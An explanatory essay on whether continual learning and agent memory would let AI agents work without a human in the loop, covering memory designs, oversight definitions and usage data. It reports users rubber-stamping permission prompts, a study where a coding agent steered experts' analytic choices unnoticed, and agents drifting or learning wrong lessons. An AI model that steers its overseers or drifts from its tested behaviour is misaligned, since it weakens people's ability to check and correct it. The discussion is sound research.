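# Would continual learning and memory let AI agents work without a human in the loop, and what would that mean for oversight?

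## What continual learning, agent memory and a human in the loop are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a task, takes an action such as opening a file or sending a message, reads the result, and continues until it finishes. Continual learning is an agent's ability to keep changing in lasting ways from what it encounters in use after its developer releases it. Most agents have little of this ability. They forget, so the people who work with them have to explain the same things again. This is why some people argue that an agent with a lasting memory, or one that learns on the job, could work for months without a person in the loop.

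That argument involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the work still gets done without a person, and the other is whether it stays safe, lawful and accountable. A firm might no longer need its accounts clerk to tell an agent how a supplier numbers its invoices, but still need someone to be accountable for the payments.

### Why a released model starts each session afresh

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces for a given input. The developer sets the weights by training the model and then freezes them, so the model doesn't learn while people are using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers do collect feedback and release new versions, but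 they train and test each version before users get it.

Information about the current task reaches the model separately, through its context window. This is the text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write an agent's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), a probability distribution over what it does next, given weights θ and context c. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour only by changing θ or c. If the weights are frozen and the context is emptied at the end of each session, nothing carries over. A larger window delays the problem, but different experiences must still share limited space, and every extra page requires more computation.

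Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call an agent of this kind episodic. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that forgets has no head start when a hard customer request it worked through today comes back tomorrow. But forgetting also lets a designer reason about safety one task at a time, as Ding and colleagues note. If the present instructions are clean and the agent has permission for its present actions, earlier tasks can do no harm, because the agent retains nothing from them.

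### What counts as continual learning

Subramani, Arike and co-authors give a two-part definition in their 2026 essay series on continual learning, which includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates during deployment, which is more or less a yes-or-no matter. It is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and skills efficiently from those updates, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

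Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when new learning overwrites them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of how well agents improve over a series of work assignments, traces the problem to 1989 research on networks that learned one thing after another with the same weights. Forgetting differs from a failure to persist, in which the new lesson itself is lost when the session closes. Persistence is a matter of degree. An update that lasted through a single session that ran for months without a reset would count as persistent, even if somebody erased it at the end.

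*Continual Learning Exam* puts the general case in one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the agent's weights, s is whatever the agent stores outside them, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that uses e to update θ and s. An agent that has frozen weights and keeps notes is the special case in which only s changes.

Subramani, Arike and co-authors divide what can change into five places:

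- The weights. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on records of real use, with updates as often as every five hours.
- The context window. An agent can carry a long record of its own earlier attempts and choose better actions on the strength of it, for as long as the record stays in the window.
- Memory banks, which are stores outside the model that the agent reads back into its context when it needs them. A plain text file will do, such as the CLAUDE.md file of project notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads.
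- The surrounding program, or scaffold, which decides when to call the model and what to do with its answers. SICA, an experimental coding agent, rewrites its own program, and in doing so went from 17% to 53% on SWE-Bench, a test made of real software repairs.
- The tools. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, writes small programs for things it has managed to do and keeps them to use again.

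The categories overlap (Voyager's library could count as a memory bank), but some things clearly fall outside them. An agent that searches a company's policy manual but never writes to it or to any other store has not learned anything. Running continuously doesn't make an agent a learner either. Ding and colleagues observe that an agent that runs once a day and consults its own notes retains information from its past, while one that runs constantly but clears everything between requests does not. When a person types the lesson into the memory file, a human is still in the loop, but Subramani, Arike and co-authors would count this as a less effective form of learning, since human effort is slow and scarce.

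The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses "continual learning" more narrowly, to mean only changes to a model's weights. It excludes a chatbot that recalls a user's name, since the chatbot is only looking something up. It draws this line because an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The narrow sense is also older. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) traces how the idea spread from weights to memory, skills and other parts outside the model, and *Continual Learning Exam* gives both the classical definition and the newer one.

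The broad sense seems more useful for judging whether agents can get work done without people, because once an agent retains a lesson, a clerk doesn't have to repeat it, regardless of where the agent stored it. Where the lesson is stored does matter for oversight, but only as a rough guide to some other properties of the update.

### Bounded, legible and shared updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* separates three such properties.

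Updates are bounded if they can move the agent only a limited distance from the version that testers examined, and unbounded if they can move it arbitrarily far. The tested version is a snapshot, which is the agent's exact state at one moment, including its memory and weights. Drift is the difference in behaviour between that snapshot and the agent now running. Rollback is a return to an earlier snapshot.

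An update is legible if a person can read and understand it, and inscrutable if not. A sentence in a text file is legible, while a small adjustment to millions of weights usually isn't. But where an update is stored doesn't determine whether it is legible. Some memory banks outside the weights store documents as arrays of numbers that only the model can use, so people can't read them. Researchers can also sometimes work out what a change to the weights has done.

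An update is individual if it affects one running copy of the agent, and shared if several copies draw on it. For example, Claude Code can split a job among subagents that all read the same CLAUDE.md file. Spark, a memory service that Tablan and colleagues built and tested, shares updates more widely. Whatever one agent writes there becomes available to every other connected agent, including those that serve other users or run on different models, so good and bad lessons both spread quickly.

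All three are matters of degree, and they vary independently. For example, a note telling an agent to trust any change of bank details that a supplier sends by email is legible, but it could redirect a great deal of money. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* rates the risks as much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, and worse still when many copies share opaque memories. This forecast is based on argument, and most of the agents it covers do not exist yet.

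### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a firm has an agent handle its suppliers' invoices from January through June. The agent reads each emailed invoice, looks for the matching purchase order and delivery record, and checks the amount and bank details. It then either prepares the payment or writes to the supplier about what is wrong. One supplier, Harker, bills every order in two halves, so none of its invoices match their orders.

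Without memory, the agent starts each invoice with frozen weights and an empty context. In January it flags Harker's invoice as a mismatch, and the clerk explains about the halves. In June it is still flagging Harker's invoices for the same reason, so the clerk has to remember the explanation. But the agent the firm has in June is exactly the one it tested in January.

An agent with text notes writes a rule to a file after the clerk's first explanation: when Harker bills half an order, wait for the other half and match the pair. Tablan and colleagues used nearly the same arrangement, in which an agent stores one when–then rule after each episode. The model's weights don't change. Anyone can open the file, and deleting the line removes the rule. By June, however, the file may have several hundred lines, and it's possible that nobody has read them all or could predict their combined effect,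 even though each line is readable.

In the remaining version, a training run adjusts the weights every night, using the day's invoices and corrections. By the end of June, the running agent is about 180 updates away from the tested snapshot. The agent handles Harker correctly, but there is no written line that explains why. The firm can store each night's snapshot and roll back to any of them, but it then loses everything the agent has learned since, both good and bad. The updates are bounded only if somebody has imposed a limit, and they are shared only if the vendor pools them across its customers.

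### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if the agent cannot act or continue until a person approves or supplies something. A human is on the loop if the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human is out of the loop if the agent runs and nobody can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes roughly these distinctions and also lists a role called human in command, for the person who determines how the system works at a high level. An unattended run is a stretch of work in which no person approves, corrects or informs the agent. A run can be unattended even with a human on the loop, as long as that person never steps in.

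The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways. The European guidelines in *Human Agency and Oversight* describe it as the capability for human intervention in every decision, which could go unused for years. On a stricter reading, the agent has to wait for a person. That reading is better for a debate about removing people, because it identifies the points where work would stop without them.

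Oversight is the ability of people to know what a system does, to judge it, and to correct or stop it, and none of these terms means the same thing. Suppose the firm's clerk must approve every payment and clicks "approve" without reading. She is in the loop, because the agent waits for her, but her click provides almost no oversight. European regulators take the same view. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and, AEPD adds, the information, the time and an opportunity to act before the decision takes effect. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day has to read 21 pages a minute. *Human Oversight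 of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's own privacy supervisor (EDPS), treats a decision as in effect automated if the person accepts it mainly because a system produced it. The British regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), likewise classes a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. These rules protect individuals, so they often won't cover a payment to a company, but their test is sensible for invoices too.

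A human in the loop can fail to stop dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows them. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so a trial with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that removes most of the prompts. But neither fact easily explains why the rate fell within a session.

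Chiodo and colleagues would sort the clerks differently. They model the whole arrangement as a machine that sometimes queries a human, and they call a query real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, not counting a halt as a result. If the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring". A clerk who studies every invoice but can only approve or halt therefore falls into the same category as the one who reads nothing. That seems harsh when money is leaving a bank account, though they grant that the power to halt can be a crucial safety role. If the clerk instead picks the right purchase order from a list at the end, her part is an "endpoint action", and if she answers the agent's questions throughout the job, it is an "involved interaction". The scale measures how much the person contributes to the result. Chiodo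 and colleagues hold that a greater contribution tends to help safety as well, because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing. They may be right, but a clerk could answer twenty questions about order numbers without ever seeing the bank details.

Suppose a finance manager replaces the clerk and reads a report every Friday on the payments that went out that week. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, calls this "after-the-loop", but warns that all such terms depend on how broadly one draws the loop. The manager is out of the loop for any single payment, since the money has gone. EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still intervene at that stage, before the output takes effect. But she is on the loop for the six-month deployment, as long as she can pause the agent or have a bad note deleted before Monday. If the firm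 held all payments until Friday evening, she would be on the loop for every payment too, even with the same report.

The firm may instead tell the agent to ask for help only when it is unsure. A person is then in the loop only for the cases the agent refers, so the arrangement depends on how reliably the agent detects when it needs help. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over control in unusual situations as a common mistake about oversight.

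### Teaching an agent and authorising it

People also give agents feedback to learn from, and some writers call that a human in the loop as well. Chiodo and colleagues rightly leave human input during training out of their account, because it is a different job from authorising actions. In the experiments of Tablan and colleagues, an agent deals with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, it receives either just a verdict of right or wrong, or that verdict plus the correct sequence of actions if it failed. This feedback can change how the agent acts later, but it comes too late to permit or prevent anything in that conversation. A person who authorises payments can stop a payment before it is made, but if the agent has no memory, that person's decisions don't influence how it acts in future.

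A single click can both approve an agent's action and train the agent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. The invoice agent with nightly training could work the same way: the clerk's "approve" releases the payment and then goes into that night's training data as evidence that the payment was right. If she approves a doubtful payment without reading the invoice, she lets it through and teaches the agent to make more like it. If the firm decides it no longer needs her approvals, it loses both the check on payments and a source of corrections for the agent.

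## The argument for removing people, and what people in the loop do

The case for doing without the clerk altogether has four premises:

1. People stay in the loop mainly because agents forget context and corrections.
2. Memory and continual learning can cure the forgetting.
3. An agent cured of it can work for months without help.
4. Whoever can run agents unattended will do so.

If all four premises hold, people will drop out of most of the work that agents do. This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from writers who disagree with one another. None of them asserts all four premises, and at least one would probably be alarmed by the conclusion.

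### Who holds which premise

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the argument closest to the premise about forgetting. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes the more than a hundred hours he spent on language-model tools to tidy the show's transcripts and pick out clips. He rates the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks and calls that impressive, but they don't improve with practice the way his human editors did. When he drafts an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs. They become good after he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. So he still hires a human for his transcripts. He thought that if AI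 progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

This claim is about why models don't replace employees, and it doesn't explain why people approve and check what agents do. Patel's forecasts also imply that AI will complete week-long projects on its own about four years before it can learn on the job as easily as a person does. He would bet at even odds on 2028 for an AI that does his small business's taxes from start to finish, a job that would take a competent general manager a week. His date for an AI that learns white-collar work as easily as a person does is 2032.

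Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that agents will get memory because it makes them more useful. Herd compares an agent without memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who could do simple tasks from written instructions. But even data entry goes better once a person has learned the common errors and odd cases, and supervising someone who can't learn them is maddening. Memory would also save an agent from repeating the large amount of computation it took to solve a hard problem. Herd thought this wouldn't require a breakthrough, because limited forms of memory already existed in April 2025: summaries of the task so far, searchable stores of past work, and extra training on new material.

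But he didn't think forgetting was the main obstacle at the time. After looking into agent projects, he concluded that agents weren't competent enough, either for most work or for choosing what to remember. He also meant the post as a warning, because an agent that learns new beliefs may come to act on different goals. A commenter under Herd's post goes further and says that missing memory is probably the only thing preventing drop-in remote workers, meaning AI systems that a firm could take on much as it hires remote employees.

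Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that agents need to learn as people do. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests that firms could instead use curated examples of what they want, purpose-built tools and periodic retraining. He thinks most haven't done so because models improve so fast that it isn't yet worth the effort. He also reports a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who gives even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028 and expects AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

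None of these writers argues for months of unattended work. Patel comes closest when he imagines an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel as well as a human would, but it would presumably learn this from his regular corrections.

### What a firm needs people for

The firm needs the clerk's explanation about Harker for the work to succeed, and her signature on payments for it to be safe and legitimate. The amount and the bank details are usually right, and the agent would have paid the same sum without her, but her signature matters when something is wrong. It also means that somebody with authority over the firm's money has agreed to spend it.

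Forgetting mainly affects the need for explanations. So if agents stop forgetting and can then work for months, it follows only that the work would succeed without people. The premise that firms will run agents unattended when they can is a prediction about behaviour, and it could come true whether or not the payments are safe. The four premises therefore support the conclusion that people will leave the loop, but not that they can safely do so.

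Technology executives blur the same distinction when they promise that there will always be humans in the loop. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) says they might mean people who prompt and steer an AI, people who take over at key moments, or people who review the finished work. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator could book a restaurant or buy concert tickets, but it handed control to the user to enter login and payment details. Lack of memory can't be the reason for that handover, since a memory could easily hold a card number. Axios suggests that the promise may only hold until AI improves. That seems likely for much of the steering, but less likely for entering payment details.

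An exchange about tax returns shows how an argument can shift from one kind of need to the other. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who doubts that people will want an AI to do their taxes, or that governments will allow it, given the risk of fines and jail. He answers that human accountants make mistakes too. His own, at a prestigious firm, once left city tax off his forms entirely, and Mowshowitz caught the mistake by reading them. This is a fair answer about accuracy, and he may well be right that AI will meet a higher standard. But by his account the taxpayer still pays the penalty when an honest mistake gets through, so someone is still responsible for the return.

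### Which human roles memory could take over

The premise about forgetting is that people are in the loop mainly to supply what agents lose. One way to test it is to list the purposes people in the loop serve. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine reasons a lawmaker might require a person in an automated decision. They were not writing about agent memory, so the last column below is an inference from their definitions.

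| Role | What the person does | Could memory take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches errors, adjusts results to the case at hand, counters bias | Partly: repeated errors and known special cases |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | No |
| Justification | Gives reasons for a decision | Partly: an accurate record of reasons would help |
| Dignity | Ensures that people aren't treated as mere data | No |
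| Accountability | Bears legal or moral responsibility | No |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slows the process down | No: memory would speed it up |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | No |
| Interface | Passes information between users and the system | Largely |

Memory would help most with what Crootof and colleagues call situational correction. Their example is a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would adjust the estimate. An agent that had recorded the refusal wouldn't need the physician to repeat it. Harker's half-invoices are the same sort of fact, though in both cases somebody has to tell the agent once.

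Other errors have little to do with forgetting. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and 44% is still terrible, but the reviewers probably removed many errors. The system had sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and went ahead when they didn't reply. If it had learned from its own results, it might have come to treat a missing reply as evidence of guilt.

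The answer is no in most of the table's rows, but the premise could still hold, because it includes the word "mainly" and a single role could take up nearly all the hours that people spend in the loop. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in loops are stand-ins. If so, forgetting doesn't explain why those people are there, and fixing it wouldn't remove the reason they are there.

A person also won't necessarily fill a role well just because memory can't fill it. Crootof and colleagues describe the collision of the US Navy ship McCain, on which neither of two helmsmen realised that the wrong station was steering. The notification was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while the developers of the navigation system faced no known consequences. Crootof and colleagues call a person who absorbs blame in this way a "liability sponge". A person can absorb blame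 without any power over the outcome, but needs that power to correct errors.

### What people do when they supervise a coding agent

The best evidence on what people do in the loop comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some were full Claude Code sessions, and others were single tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

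Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic explains this as people approving each step at first, then letting the agent work while they watch for trouble, which amounts to moving from in the loop to on the loop. It acknowledges that experienced users may also be setting harder tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

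Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort half a million interruptions and half a million completed turns by reason, and the results allow a rough estimate of how much difference memory would make.

People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7% of cases the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Only the missing context and corrections look like the result of forgetting, and perhaps only some of those, because Anthropic didn't separate repeated corrections from new ones.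 These reasons cover only about two-thirds of interruptions, so forgetting may also have caused some of the rest.

When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). An agent that remembered its user's preferences could settle some of the choices and vague requests without asking. Settling all of them would eliminate 48% of these stops, but that surely overestimates what memory could do. Credentials and approvals are mostly matters of permission, and an agent that remembers a password may still lack permission to use it. Forgetting could be the biggest single reason these users get involved, but the figures give little support to the claim that it accounts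 for most of their involvement.

Two other findings suggest the same thing. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to memory, though its staff may have written better notes in those months. In the customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If people stayed mainly because the work would fail without them, we would expect more involvement on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, so how much people supervise may depend more on how much effort it takes than on how badly the agent needs it.

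All this evidence comes from one developer, Anthropic, which used its own model, Claude, to do the sorting. Nearly half of its customers' tool calls were for software engineering, where it's unusually easy to test whether something works. Overall, 73% of their tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, but Anthropic treats that as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

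### Newer figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. They also seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Users approve almost every permission prompt, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code puts to them.

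Knowing the subject also makes a difference. In the same 400,000 sessions, novices achieved a success that could be confirmed, for example by a passing test, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so one judgement may have influenced the other. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. An agent could keep the rules in a file, but it would have to know what the right answer looks like to notice a case where the rules give the wrong one.

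Many users no longer approve every action. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In August, Anthropic made automated approval the default on most individual and team plans. This is good evidence that people will run agents with less supervision when they can. It also suggests that forgetting wasn't what kept users approving commands, since they stopped while agents still forgot.

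A shortage of attention may also push people out of the loop. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). But people there are still involved in the work. In a September report, the company rated Claude as "lead" on 26% of its research and development work and as fully autonomous on none of it (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

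### Whether forgetting is the main limit

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to the premise about forgetting in a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz reprints. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and that the lack of it could well be what limits models at Patel's podcast work. But he thought something else limited them on most useful tasks. When agents wrote software by themselves in mid-2025, they couldn't match a human who had three hours, usually because they were bad at acting as agents or were generally confused.

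His example soon went out of date. By early 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Agents became much more capable in those months even though they still didn't learn on the job as people do. This is what we would expect if Greenblatt was right about the main limit in 2025.

It is harder to say whether he is still right. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI in November. Without human help, its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). If forgetting were the main limit everywhere, results would probably vary less between kinds of task. But the coding tasks may also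 require more knowledge of a particular system, which is the kind of knowledge an agent loses between sessions.

The premise about forgetting could also become more accurate as models get better at reasoning and using tools, because more of their remaining failures may then come from not knowing how a particular firm or client does things. The premise is already plausible for work like Patel's, where a good result is whatever suits one person's taste. For software in general, the evidence still favours Greenblatt's view that agents have other problems too.

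Greenblatt also thought machine learning was closer to human learning than Patel did. He argued that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could work in a similar way. Models are worse at it, he said, because they learn less from each example and judge their own work less reliably. He expected both weaknesses to shrink. But poor self-judgement makes it harder for agents with memory to work without people. An agent that wrongly concludes it handled an invoice well will remember the wrong lesson, so until its judgement is reliable, someone or something else has to tell it how it did.

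### A bookkeeper who forgets nothing

Suppose the firm hires a human bookkeeper with a perfect memory. She knows how every supplier numbers its invoices, and nobody has to correct her twice. The firm no longer needs a colleague to remind the bookkeeper of things, but it will still have an auditor examine the books and want a second signature on large payments.

Her memory doesn't remove the reasons for either. If she misread a discount clause in March, she will misapply it every time from then on. If she is dishonest, she will remember which kinds of payment nobody has ever queried. The firm's owners and its bank can't directly check what she knows or intends, so they want somebody independent to check the books. Being good at the job also doesn't entitle her to spend the firm's money alone. After a few clean audits, the auditor may check a smaller sample, and the owners may raise the amount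 above which she needs a second signature. But she earns this trust through good results that other people have checked, and a good memory helps only as far as it improves those results.

Some of this doesn't carry over to an AI agent. The agent has no gambling debts, although a fraudulent email might still fool it. The firm can also test a copy of it on ten thousand old invoices, far more than it could ask a bookkeeper to work through. Mowshowitz also points out that a tax return breaks down into parts that a person or another AI can check. A second AI might well catch a wrong total, so accuracy alone may not require the second signature to be human. The check would be weaker if both agents ran on the same model or read the same notes, since they could easily make the same mistake.

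In other respects the firm has more reason to check the agent than to check the bookkeeper. She knows she could lose her job or go to prison. Nobody can punish the agent in a comparable way, so a person has to be responsible for what it does, and that person ought to have enough control over it for this to be fair. The same agent may also work for thousands of firms and repeat one mistake in all of them. And if it keeps learning, the agent paying invoices in June will have changed since it passed the test on the ten thousand old ones.

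So the case for an audit and a second signature applies to agents as well as bookkeepers. It's less clear that a human signature would still be an effective check. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Five of the decisions in the analysis, including the final recommendation, had two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants didn't know about the coin flips.

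On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which might be chance. But the earlier decisions had already largely determined the recommendation. The coin flips on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

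Both options were defensible, so Herdağdelen and colleagues haven't shown that these specialists would have accepted a plain error, and accepting a reasonable suggestion isn't a failure. But a second signature is useful only if the signer might reach a different conclusion. If the invoice agent has decided which order a payment belongs to, which discount applies and which delivery record to trust, a manager who reads its summary and signs may be approving conclusions that the agent reached several steps earlier. The bookkeeper's auditor avoids this by getting some evidence elsewhere, for example by asking the bank for a statement and the supplier for its record of what the firm owes.

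## How agents remember and learn after release, and how well it works

When the clerk explains that Harker bills every order in two halves, she tells the agent something it could not have learned in training. To avoid needing the explanation again, the agent has to record it, find it when Harker's next invoice arrives, and use it to handle that invoice correctly. Most agents try to do this with written records. Ding and colleagues observe that always-on agents adapt mainly by consulting stored experience, skills and tools rather than by changing their weights.

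### What happens to a written lesson

OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own servers, has a very simple memory. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), its working folder contains text files that set out its character, rules and skills, and the agent can edit them. The program puts these files into the context window on every turn, so the agent doesn't need to search them. But by default, the program cuts off each file at 20,000 characters. An invoice agent that kept its supplier rules in one such file, at 100 characters each, would start losing rules after about 200.

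A larger store takes more steps to use and maintain. After each task, the agent writes an entry and files it among the others. Before the next task, it retrieves a few entries that look relevant, and occasionally it has to correct or delete old ones. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a stored lesson is useful only if it still exists, the agent can reach it, the agent uses it, and using it improves the result. Because all four conditions must hold, small failure rates compound. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson would help in only about 66% of cases.

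Writing a good entry is hard because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself wouldn't, according to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay which predicts that text memory will become good enough for most purposes. The model has to separate what it learned in this session from what was already in its weights, and predict how the copy will read the note, while using as few words as possible. The essay suggests this is why memory worked so badly when it first came out, with ChatGPT storing plenty of irrelevant facts. A note that Harker's invoices come in pairs would be more useful than one that invoice 4471 turned out to be fine, which wouldn't help with later work.

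Agents also rewrite their notes to keep them short, and the rewriting can introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested models that drew lessons from records of past tasks. Models that worked through the records in batches and updated their lessons each time, as an agent on the job would, scored 17 to 38 points lower than models that saw all the records at once. Every lesson was in the context window during the test, so a failed search can't explain the gap. One possible error is merging lessons from different kinds of task. The invoice agent might turn "Harker bills in halves" into "suppliers often bill in halves", and then delay other suppliers' payments while waiting for invoices that will never come.

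Retrieval can fail even if the notes are good. As the store grows, an entry may rank too low in the search results for the agent to see it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. The agent may also retrieve a lesson that doesn't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measures this on a series of code repairs in which the same families of task recur. Restricting the search to lessons from the same family, without changing the stored lessons, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger trial of 27 randomly ordered series, the agent with memory sorted by family scored 0.063 higher than the agent with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than the agent that never updated its memory, which implies that the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates.

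The agent then has to apply what it finds. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model, Kimi K2.5, that brings up stored notes in conversations where they don't belong. Better evidence comes from *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had agents repeatedly play an obscure game called Earthborne Rangers. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. The agents hadn't written this advice, so poor note-taking doesn't explain the small gain. But a more detailed guide that Epoch AI later wrote, with step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect, so the original advice was probably part of the problem.

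Revising notes may be the step agents do worst. An outside audit of the same test found that agents often filled their notes with anecdotes irrelevant to strategy and left contradictions in them. If Harker switches to single invoices in April, the note that was right in January will cause errors until the agent revises it.

### Why it is harder to change the weights

Training changes weights in small steps. The program measures how wrong the model's output is on some examples, a quantity called the loss, L, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

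θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size and ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. L measures error only on the examples it contains, but the model uses the same weights for everything else it can do. If those examples are all Harker's invoices, L doesn't measure damage to the model's French or its knowledge of tax law, which is how a simple update causes catastrophic forgetting.

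One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving weights that earlier tasks relied on:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The θᵢ* are the old weights, Fᵢ estimates how much each one mattered to the old tasks, and λ sets how strongly to protect the important ones. A high λ preserves old abilities but makes the model slow to learn new ones, which researchers call the stability–plasticity trade-off. Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* says such add-ons reduce forgetting but lists new problems: the system may use the wrong add-on, add-ons can conflict when engineers merge them, and the model can still drift over a long period.

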